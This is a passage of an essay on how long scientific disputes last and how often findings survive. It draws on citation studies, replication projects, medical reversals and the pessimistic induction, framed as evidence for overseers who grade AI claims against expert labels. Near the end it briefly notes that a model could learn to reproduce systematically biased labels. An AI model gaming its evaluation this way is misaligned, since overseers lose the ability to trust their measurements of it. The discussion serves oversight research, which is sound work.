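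Bruggeman, Traag and Uitermark (2012), in *Detecting Communities through Network Data*, objected that scientists often cite a paper to attack it, yet the original method counts such a citation as a positive tie. When they allowed for negative ties, even a small proportion changed the groups considerably. They also argued that the groups found without this correction are specialties, not opposing camps. A cell biologist and an epidemiologist who study smoking, for example, may agree completely but never cite each other.

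In their reply, *Symmetry Is Beautiful*, Shwed and Bearman say that their critics misunderstood what the groups were for. They also call the alternative self-defeating, because somebody has to read each citation to decide whether it is hostile, which brings back the expert judgement they wanted to avoid. That is a fair point about the alternative, but it does not resolve the complaint that modularity may track specialisation.

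Evidence from another field favours the critics here. *Mapping Interdisciplinary Fields* traced the modularity of HIV/AIDS research in two journals from 1988 to 2008, linking papers that shared references. Modularity rose even as the field advanced rapidly, then dropped sharply in both journals at the end of the 1990s, after they began labelling articles with discipline-like categories. The labels are unlikely to have settled researchers' disagreements.

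The citation test is a promising way to measure how long disputes last, but nobody has yet applied it to a suitable sample. Shwed and Bearman chose their settled cases because they were settled. The test can date a known consensus and might flag a likely one, but six selected cases cannot establish the rate at which disputes resolve.

### Counting disagreement

Lamers and colleagues took a simpler approach and searched for the words scientists use when they disagree. They searched about 145 million sentences that cite other work, taken from the full text of more than four million articles in Elsevier journals. They tried 65 searches, such as "controversy" or "no consensus" near "studies", and had two people judge up to fifty sentences from each. They kept the 23 searches for which at least 80% of the sampled sentences expressed real disagreement.

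These matched 0.31% of the citing sentences. The share varied about tenfold between fields:

| Field | Citing sentences that signal disagreement, 2000–2015 |
|---|---|
| Social sciences and humanities | 0.61% |
| Biomedical and health sciences | 0.41% |
| Life and earth sciences | 0.29% |
| Physical sciences and engineering | 0.15% |
| Mathematics and computer science | 0.06% |

The absolute figures are too low because the team preferred missing disagreements to counting false ones. Earlier studies counted only negative or disputing citations, a narrower category, yet found 2.4% and 0.8%. The comparison between fields is more useful. Within the natural sciences, disagreement was more common where researchers cannot experiment on what they study, such as dinosaurs, ancient sediments and planets. Lamers and colleagues suggest that progress in these fields depends more on debate over limited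 evidence. An overseer who must judge a claim about AI systems that do not exist yet is in a similar position.

Evans, Gomez and McFarland (2016), in *Measuring Paradigmaticness of Disciplines Using Text*, found a similar ordering by another method. They reasoned that researchers who share a theory will concentrate on a small set of key terms, and measured how widely each discipline's vocabulary was spread across about 168,000 titles and abstracts. By this measure, the natural sciences showed more agreement than the social sciences. As a warning about such measures, they recall that Derek de Solla Price ranked sciences by how quickly their citations went out of date, but other researchers later found that his index mostly reflected how fast each literature was growing.

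The amount of disagreement in a field's journals doesn't show how long its disputes last. A field where ten disputes begin each year and last two years each will have about twenty open at any time, and so will a field where one begins each year and lasts twenty years. Their journals might contain the same amount of disagreement, but an overseer who waits for disputes to resolve before checking an AI's claims could do so in the first field and would be able to check almost nothing in the second. The amount of disagreement in print also depends on how people in the field write. In some of the humanities, authors are expected to present their argument as an attack on somebody else's, whereas two engineers may disagree for years without using the word "controversial".

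In physics and engineering, the rate of disagreement fell from one citing sentence in 529 in 2000 to one in 809 in 2015. We can't tell from this trend alone whether disputes ended sooner, fewer began, or larger teams argued matters out before publishing.

Wikipedia is one of the few places where someone has timed the disputes themselves. In *Contested Citations*, Yang, Costas and colleagues (2025) defined a dispute as at least two editors adding or removing the same scientific source three or more times within seven days. They found 2,221 disputes, and in nearly every subject the median one lasted less than a day. These durations describe editing and reveal little about how long scientific disagreements last. The team also notes that some arguments may have moved to the discussion page, in which case the records would mark them as over while they continued.

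In the same study, Yang and colleagues also ran a survival analysis with censoring, but for a different interval, the time from a paper's publication to its first dispute on Wikipedia. More than a million of the papers had never been in a dispute, and the method counts each of these as undisputed for as long as it has been observed. At any given age, papers that were free to read were about 1.45 times as likely as others to enter their first dispute. Researchers could therefore time scientific disputes with standard statistical tools, but they lack a list of disputes with dates.

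### Do experts change their minds or get replaced?

The physicist Max Planck thought that a new truth wins because "its opponents eventually die, and a new generation grows up" that already knows it, rather than because the opponents are convinced. If this were generally true, disputes would last about as long as careers, and better evidence would do little to shorten them.

Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, tested a version of the idea in biomedicine. From a group of nearly 13,000 eminent life scientists, they identified the 452 who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active in research, at an average age of 61. For each paper these scientists had published as head of a laboratory in their last five years, a program compared topics and keywords to find the most similar papers by anyone. The study treated each of the resulting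 3,076 clusters as a small subfield.

The comparison group was 31,142 subfields around papers by eminent scientists who were still alive. The team matched the papers by journal, year, number of authors and citations, and the scientists by age. It then compared the change in the number of papers after each death with the change over the same years in the matched subfields. This removes the effect of anything that changed both groups equally, such as the general growth of research. The number of papers had followed similar trends in both groups until the deaths, which makes it more credible that the deaths caused the later difference.

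After a star scientist's death, papers by former collaborators fell by 20.7% relative to the comparison group. Papers by people who had never worked with the star rose by 8.6%, which made up for the loss within five years. The increase was 38% among papers that later ranked in the most cited 1%, and there was no increase among those in the least cited quarter. The newcomers were mostly researchers from other fields, not the star's old rivals. They worked on the subfield's central topics but drew on a different literature and seldom built on the star's work.

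Some of this supports Planck. Eminent scientists appear to keep newcomers out of their subfields, and the subfields appear to change direction after they die. Azoulay and colleagues found little sign that these scientists kept newcomers out by controlling grants or journals. Outsiders seem to have been reluctant to challenge them. After an eminent scientist's death, fewer outsiders entered subfields where the scientist's close collaborators had influence over funding or publication.

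But the study counted papers. It did not measure what anybody believed or whether the star had been on the wrong side of a dispute, and most of these subfields probably had no major dispute to end. The paper warns against applying its results to fields organised differently, such as mathematics or particle physics. It also reports that earlier studies of major changes in theory gave little support to the claim that established scientists are slower to accept them. In one of those studies, David Hull and two colleagues found that age explained less than a tenth of the variation in whether British scientists accepted Darwin's theory.

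The cases in the previous section mostly fit this weaker view. Nearly all geologists came to accept moving continents between 1963 and 1968, far too quickly for one generation to have replaced another. Ostwald gave up his opposition to atoms at about 56. Mach never accepted atoms and Jeffreys never accepted moving continents, but most of their colleagues did while the two men were still alive. Planck's remark seems to describe the last holdouts better than the majority. It may also describe which questions people dare to ask. Reluctance to challenge a famous colleague could prolong disputes more than stubbornness does, since it can keep a question from being raised until that colleague dies.

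### Mathematics

Mathematics has less visible disagreement than any other field, even though some of its questions take among the longest to settle. Mathematicians rarely argue over an unproved statement. They call it a conjecture, say whether they expect it to be true, and keep looking for a proof. Disputes arise mainly when someone claims to have found a proof.

In 1611 Johannes Kepler conjectured that no arrangement of equal spheres is denser than the usual way of stacking oranges, which fills π/√18, or about 74%, of the space. Thomas Hales announced a proof 387 years later, in 1998. It ran to hundreds of pages and depended on long computer calculations. After about four years, twelve referees for the *Annals of Mathematics* reported that they were 99% certain of the proof but could not check all of the computer work. The journal published it in 2005 anyway. Hales wanted more certainty,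 so he set up a project to rewrite the whole argument in a form that a computer could verify step by step. The team finished in 2014, sixteen years after he announced the proof.

Shinichi Mochizuki's claimed proof of the ABC conjecture, from 2012, shows that without such a check, even mathematicians can disagree for years about whether an argument is valid. In 2018 Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix identified a step that they believed did not follow. Mochizuki replied that they had misunderstood the theory. A journal of his own institute published the proof in 2021, nine years after he first claimed it, when many number theorists still did not accept it.

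The Riemann hypothesis had been open since 1859, but checking its proof involved little of the delay and argument seen in the Kepler case. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof of November 2026 a day after its release. Levent Alpöge released it in a form that a computer could check, whereas Hales had to spend years translating a finished proof into such a form.

On 24 November 2026 OpenAI released an AI-generated proof about how fast the work of multiplying matrices, which are square tables of numbers, grows with their size. The method taught in school takes about *n*³ steps to multiply two *n*-by-*n* matrices, so doubling *n* means eight times the work. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a method that lowered the exponent from 3 to about 2.81, and over the following decades others lowered it to about 2.37. Many researchers expected the best possible exponent to be 2. Maier (2026)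 reports in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* that it is 9/4. OpenAI had published a method that reaches this exponent in October, and outside researchers have since proved that result again. The November paper added a proof that no method can achieve a lower exponent. With an exponent of 9/4, doubling the size of very large matrices multiplies the work by about 4.8, compared with 4 if the exponent were 2.

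An overseer who rewarded AI systems for agreeing with the experts would have done well on the Riemann hypothesis and badly on the exponent. The mathematicians had at least labelled both expectations as unproved. In fields without formal proof, an expectation that experts have held for decades can look much like a settled conclusion.

Anyone computing a resolution rate for famous mathematical problems at the end of 2025 would have recorded both of these as censored (still unresolved), one of them after 166 years. The estimate would have been low and correctly calculated, but of little use for predicting the following year. Resolution rates depend on the methods people have for finding answers, and in mathematics those methods changed within months.

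## How often do published findings survive later checks?

Once a dispute has ended, an overseer can use the verdict as a label for grading a model's claim. Labels can be wrong, as the accepted count of 48 human chromosomes was for about thirty years. No study appears to have measured how often later evidence overturns settled verdicts in general, but several groups have rechecked published findings, mostly in medicine, and counted how many still hold.

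Experts usually want more than one study before they stop arguing, so a single finding should fail later checks more often than a settled verdict. The failure rate of single findings still matters to an overseer, who may not be able to wait decades for a verdict and will be tempted to treat the best recent study as the answer.

### A half-life of 45 years

The best-known estimate comes from *Truth Survival in Clinical Research* (2002), in which Poynard, Munteanu and colleagues collected 474 conclusions about cirrhosis and hepatitis from articles published between 1945 and 1999, mostly in *The Lancet* and *Gastroenterology*. They chose the conclusion that best summed up each abstract, updated any old terminology, and gave the list in random order to six liver specialists. The specialists marked each conclusion as still true, obsolete but not false, or false, without knowing who had written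 it, when, or from what kind of study. Three votes out of six were enough to decide. In 2000, the specialists considered 285 conclusions (60%) true, 91 (19%) obsolete and 98 (21%) false.

The team then drew a survival curve, counting obsolete and false conclusions as failures and those still true as censored, which gave a half-life of 45 years. An update, *Hirsch Index and Truth Survival in Clinical Research* (Poynard, Thabut and colleagues, 2010), reports that 85% of conclusions were still true after 20 years and 52% after 40.

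Negative conclusions, such as that a treatment does not work, lasted longer than positive ones. After 50 years, 72% of them still stood, compared with 40% of positive conclusions. Poynard and colleagues think this is most likely because most of the effects researchers look for are not real, which makes "no effect" the safer conclusion. Obsolescence probably also explains part of the gap. The specialists called 25% of positive conclusions obsolete but only 2% of negative ones, presumably because a better treatment can replace one that works but does not change the finding that another is useless. Poynard and colleagues cite these percentages as evidence that obsolescence does not explain the gap, but because they count obsolete conclusions as failures, the percentages suggest that it does.

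Findings from studies with good methods were not clearly more likely to last. Researchers whose conclusions held up had more influential publication records, but this difference disappeared once the analysis accounted for time. So neither good methods nor eminence would have helped an overseer much in picking out the durable findings in advance.

### Does the half-life predict anything?

The 2009 update allows a simple test. With a constant half-life of 45 years, the share of conclusions that fail within nine years is

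1 − 2^(−9/45) ≈ 13%,

or about 37 of the 285 that were true in 2000. The published curve falls more slowly at first, losing 15% in 20 years, and at that pace about 20 would have failed. The actual number was three. Two had become false and one obsolete, while two other conclusions went back to being true. Three failures in nine years would imply a half-life of almost 600 years, which nobody should believe either.

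The judging procedure probably explains much of this. In 2000 the specialists rated every conclusion from scratch. In 2009 the team asked them to change their earlier answers if necessary, and people who have already judged something true seldom look for reasons to change their minds. Three of the original six specialists took part in 2009, along with two new ones, and an old rating stood unless three of the five voted to change it.

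The dating of failures is another weak point. In the original analysis, a conclusion from 1950 that the specialists called false in 2000 counted as having survived for 50 years, even if a trial had refuted it in 1955. LaValley and Felson pointed this out in a letter, and for the update the team estimated the year in which each conclusion had failed. The team reports that its main results did not change, but some figures changed a great deal. *Keeping up with medical 'truth'*, an editorial by Clough from the time, gives the original curve's survival at 50 years as 26%. The 2010 paper implies about 48% with one way of dividing the authors into two groups and about 36% with another, although the conclusions are the same. For conclusions from meta-analyses, which pool the results of several studies, survival was only 57% at 20 years in the 2002 analysis but 87% at 25 years in the 2010 one. Survival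 cannot rise with age, so at least one of these figures must be wrong.

The curve also counts both obsolete and false conclusions as failures, but an overseer should keep the two apart. If a 1960 paper correctly reported that one drug works better than another, and doctors have since stopped using both, the finding is obsolete but would still make a good label. When only false conclusions count as failures, the share that failed drops from 40% to 21%.

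That 21% is more trustworthy than the half-life because calculating it requires only one round of judgement and no dates. It is still the opinion of six people, who split evenly on 35 of the 474 conclusions. The 45-year half-life shouldn't be used to predict how long a new finding will last.

### Famous studies and ordinary ones

In *Contradicted and Initially Stronger Effects in Highly Cited Clinical Research*, Ioannidis (2005) compared findings with later studies instead of asking a panel. He started with articles published in leading medical journals between 1990 and 2003 and cited more than 1,000 times. Of these, 49 tested a treatment or a preventive measure, and 45 of the 49 concluded that it worked. Ioannidis then looked for other studies of the same question that were of similar or larger size, or better controlled.

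These studies contradicted seven of the 45 claims (16%). For another seven, they found a benefit no more than half as large, or one that was short-lived or limited to certain patients or settings. They confirmed 20 (44%). No comparable study had tested the other 11 (24%). Of the 34 claims they tested, the later studies contradicted 21%, and contradicted or weakened 41%.

The seven contradicted papers dealt with only four questions. Three of the papers were about vitamin E and heart disease, and two were about hormone therapy after the menopause. In the Nurses' Health Study, which followed 48,470 women, those who took hormones had 44% fewer coronary events. A later trial randomly assigned 16,608 women to hormones or a placebo and found 29% more coronary events in the hormone group. Women in the first study chose whether to take hormones, and those who did may have been healthier to begin with.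 Later research contradicted or weakened five of the six claims from studies without random assignment, but only nine of the 39 from randomised trials. Those nine trials were also smaller, with a median of 624 participants compared with 2,165 for the other randomised trials.

Highly cited papers might fail more often because they are surprising or because more people test them, so Ioannidis matched each one with a less cited article from the same journal and year. Later research contradicted or weakened ten of the 38 positive claims in the less cited articles, a proportion similar to that for the highly cited papers, but it contradicted only two outright.

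Other trials have held up better. Researchers followed up 408 randomised trials that an information service had selected for family doctors between 2002 and 2005. The service chose trials that had sound methods and measured outcomes that matter to patients. The researchers compared each result with the evidence in a medical reference work in 2019. After 12 to 17 years, newer research had reversed 35 of the findings (9%).

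Almost half of those reversals, 17 of the 35, went from no benefit to a benefit. In 2003, for example, a trial with 184 children found that the steroid dexamethasone did not bring clinically important relief from a sore throat. By 2009, a review of eight trials had found that steroids brought relief about six hours sooner. Negative findings can therefore be overturned too, despite their record in liver research. The 9% may be too low, because the researchers counted a finding as not reversed even if nobody had studied the question again.

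### Testing what doctors already do

A medical reversal occurs when a trial finds that an established practice is no better than an older or simpler one. This is closer to overturning a settled verdict, because doctors have already accepted the practice and built on it. *A decade of reversal* (2013), a study led by the physician Vinay Prasad, reviewed every original article that one major medical journal published from 2001 to 2010 and found 146 reversals. HealthDay, a health news service, reports that of the 363 articles that tested the existing standard of care, 40% reversed it, 38% reaffirmed it, and the rest were inconclusive.

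Herrera-Perez, Haslam and colleagues (2019), in *A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals*, extended the search to 3,017 trials. *The frequency of medical reversals in a cross-sectional analysis of high-impact oncology journals* did the same for cancer. The rate in each of these studies depends heavily on what one divides by:

| Study | Reversals as a share of all articles or trials on a medical practice | Reversals as a share of those testing an established practice |
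|---|---|---|
| *A decade of reversal* | 11% (146 of 1,344) | 40% (146 of 363) |
| Herrera-Perez and colleagues | 13% (396 of 3,017) | 24% (396 of 1,644) |
| Oncology journals | 4% (64 of 1,542) | 13% (64 of 495) |

The first column is low mainly because most trials test new treatments, and such trials cannot reverse an established practice in this sense. The second column is the better measure, but it doesn't mean that 40% of medical practice is useless. Researchers are more likely to pay for a large trial of an existing practice if they already doubt it, and journals may prefer to publish surprising results.

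Some of the reversals are also not firmly established. Herrera-Perez and colleagues checked their list against systematic reviews, which gather all the studies on a question. The reviews confirmed 53% of the reversals and were inconclusive about 28%. The team found no review for the remaining 20%. One entry is mammography for women in their forties, based on a trial that followed about 161,000 women for almost 11 years. Women in the screened group were 17% less likely to die of breast cancer, but the result was not statistically significant, meaning that chance alone could plausibly have produced it. The data were compatible with anything from a 34% reduction in risk to a 4% increase. That is weak evidence that screening does nothing, and official American advice has since returned to recommending it.

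### Repeating studies in the social sciences

These studies all relied on whatever later research happened to exist. A replication project instead chooses published claims and tests them again with new evidence. In the early 2010s, the psychologist Brian Nosek and colleagues repeated 100 psychology studies and matched the original results 39% of the time, according to The New York Times (2026). In a later project on cancer biology, fewer than half of 50 experiments held up.

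The largest recent effort is SCORE, which the US defence research agency DARPA funded partly to learn whether AI could predict which studies to trust. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues, 2026) tested 274 claims, all reporting positive results, from 164 papers. These were published between 2009 and 2018 in 54 journals, in fields from economics to education. The replication teams used the original materials where they could, and other researchers reviewed their plans in advance.

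A replication counted as successful if it found a statistically significant effect in the same direction as the original. By this standard, 55% of the claims replicated, or 49% if each paper counts once however many of its claims the teams tested. Counting by paper, another 10% gave a significant result in a different direction and 40% found no significant effect. Success rates ranged from 42.5% in economics to 63% in education, but some fields had so few papers that these differences could easily be due to chance.

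The effects were also much smaller in the replications. The median correlation, which measures how closely two things go together on a scale from −1 to 1, fell from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10. The share of the variation that the effect accounts for, which is the square of the correlation, fell from about 6% to 1%.

A replication can fail even when the effect is real. The typical replication was almost certain to detect an effect as large as the original study had reported, but many true effects are probably smaller. With 545 participants, the median in the replications, a study will miss a true correlation of 0.10 about a third of the time.

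The success rate also depends on the definition of success. Tyner and colleagues applied 13 definitions and got rates from 29% to 75%. The lowest rate came from counting a replication as successful only if the original effect fell within the replication's margin of error. A real effect can fail this test if it is smaller than first reported. The highest came from pooling the two studies and counting a success if the combined result was significant. This test is generous because the original study had already found a significant effect, and journals tend to publish such results.

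*Evaluation of replication success* (López-Nicolás, 2026) simulated studies with sample sizes like those in SCORE and found that one original study and one replication often contain too little information for a definite conclusion. In the real data, methods that correct for bias in the original study still rejected "no effect" for between 59% and 81% of the pairs, although their estimates were much closer to the replication's result than to the original. An overseer who marked a claim false whenever it failed to replicate would therefore make many mistakes. Judging the size of an effect would be safer than judging whether it exists.

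Some projects check only the analysis of the original data. *What We Learned from Trying to Reproduce Psychological Science* (Brodeur, Abdul Baki and Fazio, 2026) describes such a check of 64 articles from a leading psychology journal. The teams could fully reproduce the results of 58% of the articles when they started from each article's final dataset, but only 28% when they started from the raw data. A finding can be right even if its analysis can't be reproduced, or wrong despite a reproducible analysis if the sample was misleading. But these checks can be done within days of publication, so they could catch some bad labels early.

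### Refuted claims that people still cite

Even when a good trial refutes a claim, the literature may not show it for years. Tatsioni, Bonitsis and Ioannidis (2007), in *Persistence of Contradicted Claims in the Literature*, followed the idea that vitamin E protects the heart. Two studies from 1993 had found roughly 40% fewer coronary events among people who took it. In 2000 a large randomised trial called HOPE found no benefit. The team read articles that cited the 1993 studies and judged whether each one favoured vitamin E:

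| Year of citing article | Favourable | Undecided | Unfavourable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 77% | 21% | 2% |
| 2001 | 57% | 29% | 14% |
| 2005 | 50% | 16% | 34% |

Two other claims kept at least as much support after trials contradicted them. In 2006, a decade after trials had refuted the idea that beta-carotene prevents cancer, 62% of the articles citing an influential paper on the subject still supported it. The share was also 62% among articles citing a study that reported that oestrogen prevents dementia, two years after a trial had contradicted it. Nearly all the articles citing these two papers appeared in specialty journals.

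These percentages are higher than the share of researchers who still believed the claims, because people who give up on an idea mostly stop citing it. By 2006, citations of the two vitamin E studies had fallen to 20% of their peak, while citations of other articles from the same journal and year were still at 55% of their 1997 total. Even so, only 41% of the articles that cited the HOPE trial in 2005 were unfavourable to vitamin E.

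Some authors defended vitamin E by arguing that the trials had used the wrong patients, doses or outcomes, much as Pauling's side had done with vitamin C. Such objections are sometimes right. But the favourable articles on beta-carotene did not discuss the contrary trials, and their authors may not have known about them. FORRT's current project *Making Replications Count* builds tools that show researchers whether anyone has repeated the study they are about to cite.

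An overseer who counted supporting papers would still have marked the beta-carotene claim as correct in 2006. Clinical guidelines were a better source here, since none recommended beta-carotene by then.

### The same finding under different measures

The rates differ partly because the studies define failure differently. Two trials from 1994 found that stents, small mesh tubes that hold an artery open, reduced the need for repeat procedures by 31% and 42% compared with widening the artery by balloon alone. Later trials with almost 10,000 patients found a reduction of about 10%. Ioannidis classed both 1994 trials among those whose effects had shrunk. A panel like Poynard's would probably have called "stents reduce repeat procedures" true, or obsolete once better stents came along. The finding might well count as a success under SCORE's main measure, which is based on direction and statistical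 significance, but it would probably fail a test that compared effect sizes.

The samples differ as well. The liver study included conclusions that were up to 55 years old when the specialists first judged them, the trials for family doctors had already passed a quality check, and SCORE tested only positive claims that someone had the resources to repeat. Averaging the results would not give an error rate for science, and none of the results gives an error rate for claims about AI.

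An overseer can tolerate some wrong labels if the errors are random. Suppose a share *e* of yes-or-no labels is wrong, regardless of what the model says. A model that is right with probability *a* will then match the label with probability

*e* + *a*(1 − 2*e*).

If a fraction *e* of the labels is wrong, the measured gap between a better and a worse model shrinks to 1 − 2*e* of its true size. With 9% of labels wrong, 82% of the gap remains, and with 21% wrong, 58% does. The better model still scores higher, but the overseer needs more questions to detect the difference.

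Errors that mostly go in one direction are more dangerous, because a model can learn to reproduce them. In a sample of 200 papers from the SCORE programme, about 90% of the claims reported a statistically significant result, so a model that had learned to always predict one would have matched the papers about 90% of the time. It would have been right on about 55% of the claims that the SCORE teams tested again.

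## How often are the concepts themselves abandoned?

The researchers updated any old terminology in the conclusions, which dated from as far back as 1945, before the liver specialists judged them. They could do this because cirrhosis and hepatitis are still recognised diseases. A conclusion from 1780 about phlogiston is harder to update because phlogiston does not exist.

Eighteenth-century chemists thought that everything that burns contains a substance called phlogiston. In their view, a burning candle released phlogiston into the air, and a candle under a glass jar went out once the air had taken up as much as it could hold. They thought a metal that crumbled to powder when heated had lost its phlogiston, and that heating the powder with charcoal, which they believed was rich in phlogiston, turned it back into metal. The theory was useful because it explained burning, rusting and smelting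 in the same way. From the 1770s Antoine Lavoisier argued that burning materials instead combine with part of the air, which he named oxygen, and by the end of the century most chemists agreed with him.

### The pessimistic induction

The pessimistic induction is the argument that scientists will probably give up their present theories because they gave up most of their successful past theories. The philosopher Hilary Putnam's 1978 version is about theoretical terms. If those used fifty or more years ago turned out to refer to nothing real, then today's probably refer to nothing real either. Putnam thought this conclusion disastrous and looked for a way to avoid it.

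The best-known evidence comes from Larry Laudan's *A Confutation of Convergent Realism* (1981), which lists about a dozen theories that worked well for a long time but turned out to be false. They include phlogiston, the four humours of ancient medicine, the crystal spheres thought to carry the planets, the ether, and caloric, a fluid thought to flow from hot bodies to cold ones. Laudan added that for every successful past theory that still seems to describe something real, one could find half a dozen that do not.

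That ratio of six to one is a guess. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Realism and Theory Change in Science* points out that any such ratio depends on how one counts theories, and that Laudan's examples are not a random sample. Later lists by Timothy Lyons and Peter Vickers contain more impressive successes, such as Niels Bohr's correct prediction of the light that ionised helium gives off, derived from electron orbits that don't exist. But Lyons also includes John Dalton's atomic theory and Dmitri Mendeleev's periodic law. Chemists have corrected both but still use atoms and the periodic table, so a count of abandoned concepts should leave such cases out.

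The philosopher Peter Lewis argued that even an accurate ratio would not show that successful predictions are poor evidence of truth. Suppose that one theory in 50 is true, that all true theories predict successfully, and that only 5% of false ones do. Out of 1,000 theories, 20 true ones and 49 false ones will succeed, so 71% of the successful theories are false. The test is still good, since it rejects 95% of false theories. Most of the theories that pass are false because true theories are rare to begin with. This is a fair defence of testing, but it would not help an overseer much, because rewarding the successful theories would still mean rewarding mostly false ones.

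Kyle Stanford gave the argument a different basis in his book *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006). Votsis's review of the book describes its central claim as being that scientists have repeatedly failed to think of alternatives that the available evidence supported about as well as the theory they accepted. In 1850, for example, no physicist could have compared Newton's theory of gravity with Einstein's, because nobody had thought of Einstein's yet. If scientists today are in the same position, they may be choosing the best of a set of theories that doesn't include the true one.

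Ruhmkorff, in *Global and Local Pessimistic Meta-Inductions*, objects that rival theories are like suspects in a murder. If the first five suspects have alibis, we should suspect the sixth more, not less. To see how far this helps, Ruhmkorff imagines an urn with *n* balls, of which one is red and represents the true theory. There is a probability *p* that the red ball has leaked out, meaning that nobody has thought of the true theory. After someone has drawn *i* balls, all of them white, the probability of a leak is

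*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *i*/*n*)).

With 100 balls and a 10% initial chance of a leak, drawing 50 white balls raises the chance of a leak to 18% and the chance that the next ball is red from 0.9% to 1.6%. A run of failed theories therefore supports both Stanford's worry and Ruhmkorff's reply. How pessimistic one should be depends heavily on the initial chance of a leak, which nobody knows.

### Counting abandoned concepts

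A random sample is better evidence than a list of famous failures. In *The History of Science as a Graveyard of Theories*, Mizrahi searched Oxford dictionaries of chemistry and physics and a companion to the history of modern science for the words "theory", "entity" and "posit" (something whose existence a theory assumes). The search found 1,046 entries. Mizrahi randomly selected 40 and classed 32 as accepted, three as abandoned and five as debated.

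That makes 7.5% abandoned, but with a sample of only 40, the share among all 1,046 entries could plausibly be from about 2% to 20%. Mizrahi had earlier sampled 40 of 124 theories from a similar set of books and found that scientists had abandoned 15% of them, with a plausible range of about 6% to 30%. Both results are far below the six in seven that Laudan's ratio implies.

Both are probably too low, however. Three of the four books behind the earlier sample describe current science, and Ruhmkorff points out that such books may cover accepted theories more fully than abandoned ones. The later sample has the same problem, since two of its three books are modern dictionaries. Mizrahi replies that the dictionaries have entries on phlogiston and caloric, but these are the most famous abandoned concepts in chemistry and physics, and an obscure one is much less likely to have an entry. The blog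 post *A few thoughts on Moti Mizrahi's "The Pessimistic Induction"* (2015) suggests looking at the history book alone, and adds that recent theories have had less time to run into contrary evidence. Statisticians would call these recent theories censored, and Ruhmkorff proposes handling them with survival analysis.

Some of the classifications are also doubtful. Mizrahi counted "jumping genes", stretches of DNA that move from one place in the genome to another, as debated. Barbara McClintock discovered them in maize in the 1940s, and though many geneticists were slow to accept their importance, she won a Nobel Prize for the work in 1983. Biologists now trace nearly half of the human genome to such elements. Mizrahi also counted epigenesis as abandoned. This is the idea that an embryo forms its parts gradually instead of growing from a tiny complete body. Embryologists still think this is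 roughly what happens, but they gave up the vital force that some of its supporters had used to explain it. Counting epigenesis as accepted lowers the abandoned share from 7.5% to 5%.

A share of dictionary entries also differs from a share of disputes. Many accepted entries, such as ionisation energy, probably never caused a major dispute. The ether counts as one entry, but when physicists abandoned it, they also abandoned their disputes about its density, its stiffness and whether the Earth drags it along.

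The concepts that did disappear lasted for decades first. By Mizrahi's dates, phlogiston lasted from about 1703 to 1780 and caloric from about 1783 to 1850, and many chemists kept using the concept of phlogiston into the 1790s. An overseer who recorded a claim about phlogiston in 1740 and checked it ten years later would have found chemists still using the word, graded the claim by their opinion, and had no reason to think anything was wrong.

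### Subfields that lose their audience

Attention to a concept can disappear much faster than the concept itself. Kang, Danziger and colleagues (2025), in *Limited diffusion of scientific knowledge forecasts collapse*, followed 28,504 biomedical subfields taken from the earlier study of what happens after eminent scientists die. For each year, they compared a subfield's citations with its citations two years earlier, and measured the change relative to that subfield's usual variation. They called a drop a collapse if it was among the most extreme 0.5% of all such changes and attention kept declining on average afterwards. By this definition, 4,480 subfields (15.7%) collapsed.

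That percentage depends mostly on the cut-off. With a cut-off of 0.25% there were 2,297 collapses (8.1%), and with 0.1% there were 918 (3.2%). We therefore cannot use the study to estimate how often subfields collapse in any absolute sense.

The study is more informative about which subfields collapse. The team used records of who had published with whom to estimate how closely connected any two papers' authors were, and then measured whether a subfield's citations came mainly from its own authors' circle or from more distant researchers. At 20 years of age, 90.9% of the tenth of subfields with the most widely spread citations had avoided collapse, compared with 77.5% of the tenth with the least widely spread. The link remained after the team allowed for size, growth, past citations and several other factors. The odds of collapse were 74% higher for a subfield one standard deviation below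 the average spread than for one a standard deviation above.

One of their examples is a 2002 paper by Piero Anversa's group that reported evidence that the heart contains stem cells able to repair it. The paper had been cited 887 times by the end of 2019, with 55% of those citations in the first five years, but the researchers citing it did not become more varied over time. Others could not replicate the group's experiments, and in 2018 Harvard Medical School and a partner hospital recommended retracting more than 30 papers because of falsified or fabricated data.

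Most collapses are probably less dramatic. A subfield can lose citations because researchers have answered its main question, found a better method or continued the work under another name. A drop in citations therefore doesn't mean the ideas were refuted, and research often continues afterwards. More than 80% of the collapsed subfields had papers that acknowledged new grants after the collapse. Still, an overseer could reasonably be more cautious about a finding if nearly everyone who cites it has worked with its authors.

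### Is present science safer?

Laudan's examples are all old. Fahrbach, in *Pessimistic Meta-Induction and the Exponential Growth of Science*, argues that this matters because scientists have done most of their work recently. The number of journal articles published each year has doubled every 15 to 22 years for three centuries. If it doubles every *d* years, the share of all articles up to year *S* that appeared after year *T* is

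1 − 2^(−(*S* − *T*)/*d*).

If the number of scientific articles doubles every 20 years, 87.5% of all articles up to 2010 appeared after 1950. Fahrbach uses the more cautious figure of at least 80%. Scientists had abandoned every theory on Laudan's list more than a century before 2010, when they had done only about 5% of all scientific work up to that year. Fahrbach argues that the best theories have since passed far more tests and hardly changed.

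Wray (2018), in *Pessimism, Optimism, and the Exponential Growth of Science*, considers this a tacit claim that the present is privileged. A physicist in 1900 using the same formula and doubling time would have found that 87.5% of all articles to date had appeared after 1840. Most physicists believed in the ether throughout that period, yet within about twenty years they had largely given it up. Under exponential growth, most articles are recent at any date, so growth alone can't show that theories are now safe from being abandoned.

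Fahrbach answers this objection in *Scientific Revolutions and the Explosion of Scientific Evidence*, arguing that the amount and quality of evidence have grown so much that today's best theories have far more predictive success than any refuted theory had. If so, a physicist in 1900 was in a different position from one today. But Fahrbach admits in an earlier paper that nobody has yet worked out a good measure of success, and the record of Newton's mechanics is hard to call modest. In 1846 astronomers found Neptune close to where calculations based on Newton's theory had placed it.

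The growth argument gives stronger support for the claim that concepts will survive than for the claim that particular statements will. Fahrbach's own examples of stable knowledge include "There are 92 natural chemical elements" and "Infectious diseases are caused by bacteria or viruses". But chemists have found traces of other elements, including plutonium, in uranium ore. A parasite causes malaria, and in the 1980s and 1990s most biologists came to accept that misfolded proteins cause some infectious brain diseases. Nobody has given up the concepts of an element or an infection, but an overseer who graded these two sentences literally would have to mark both wrong.

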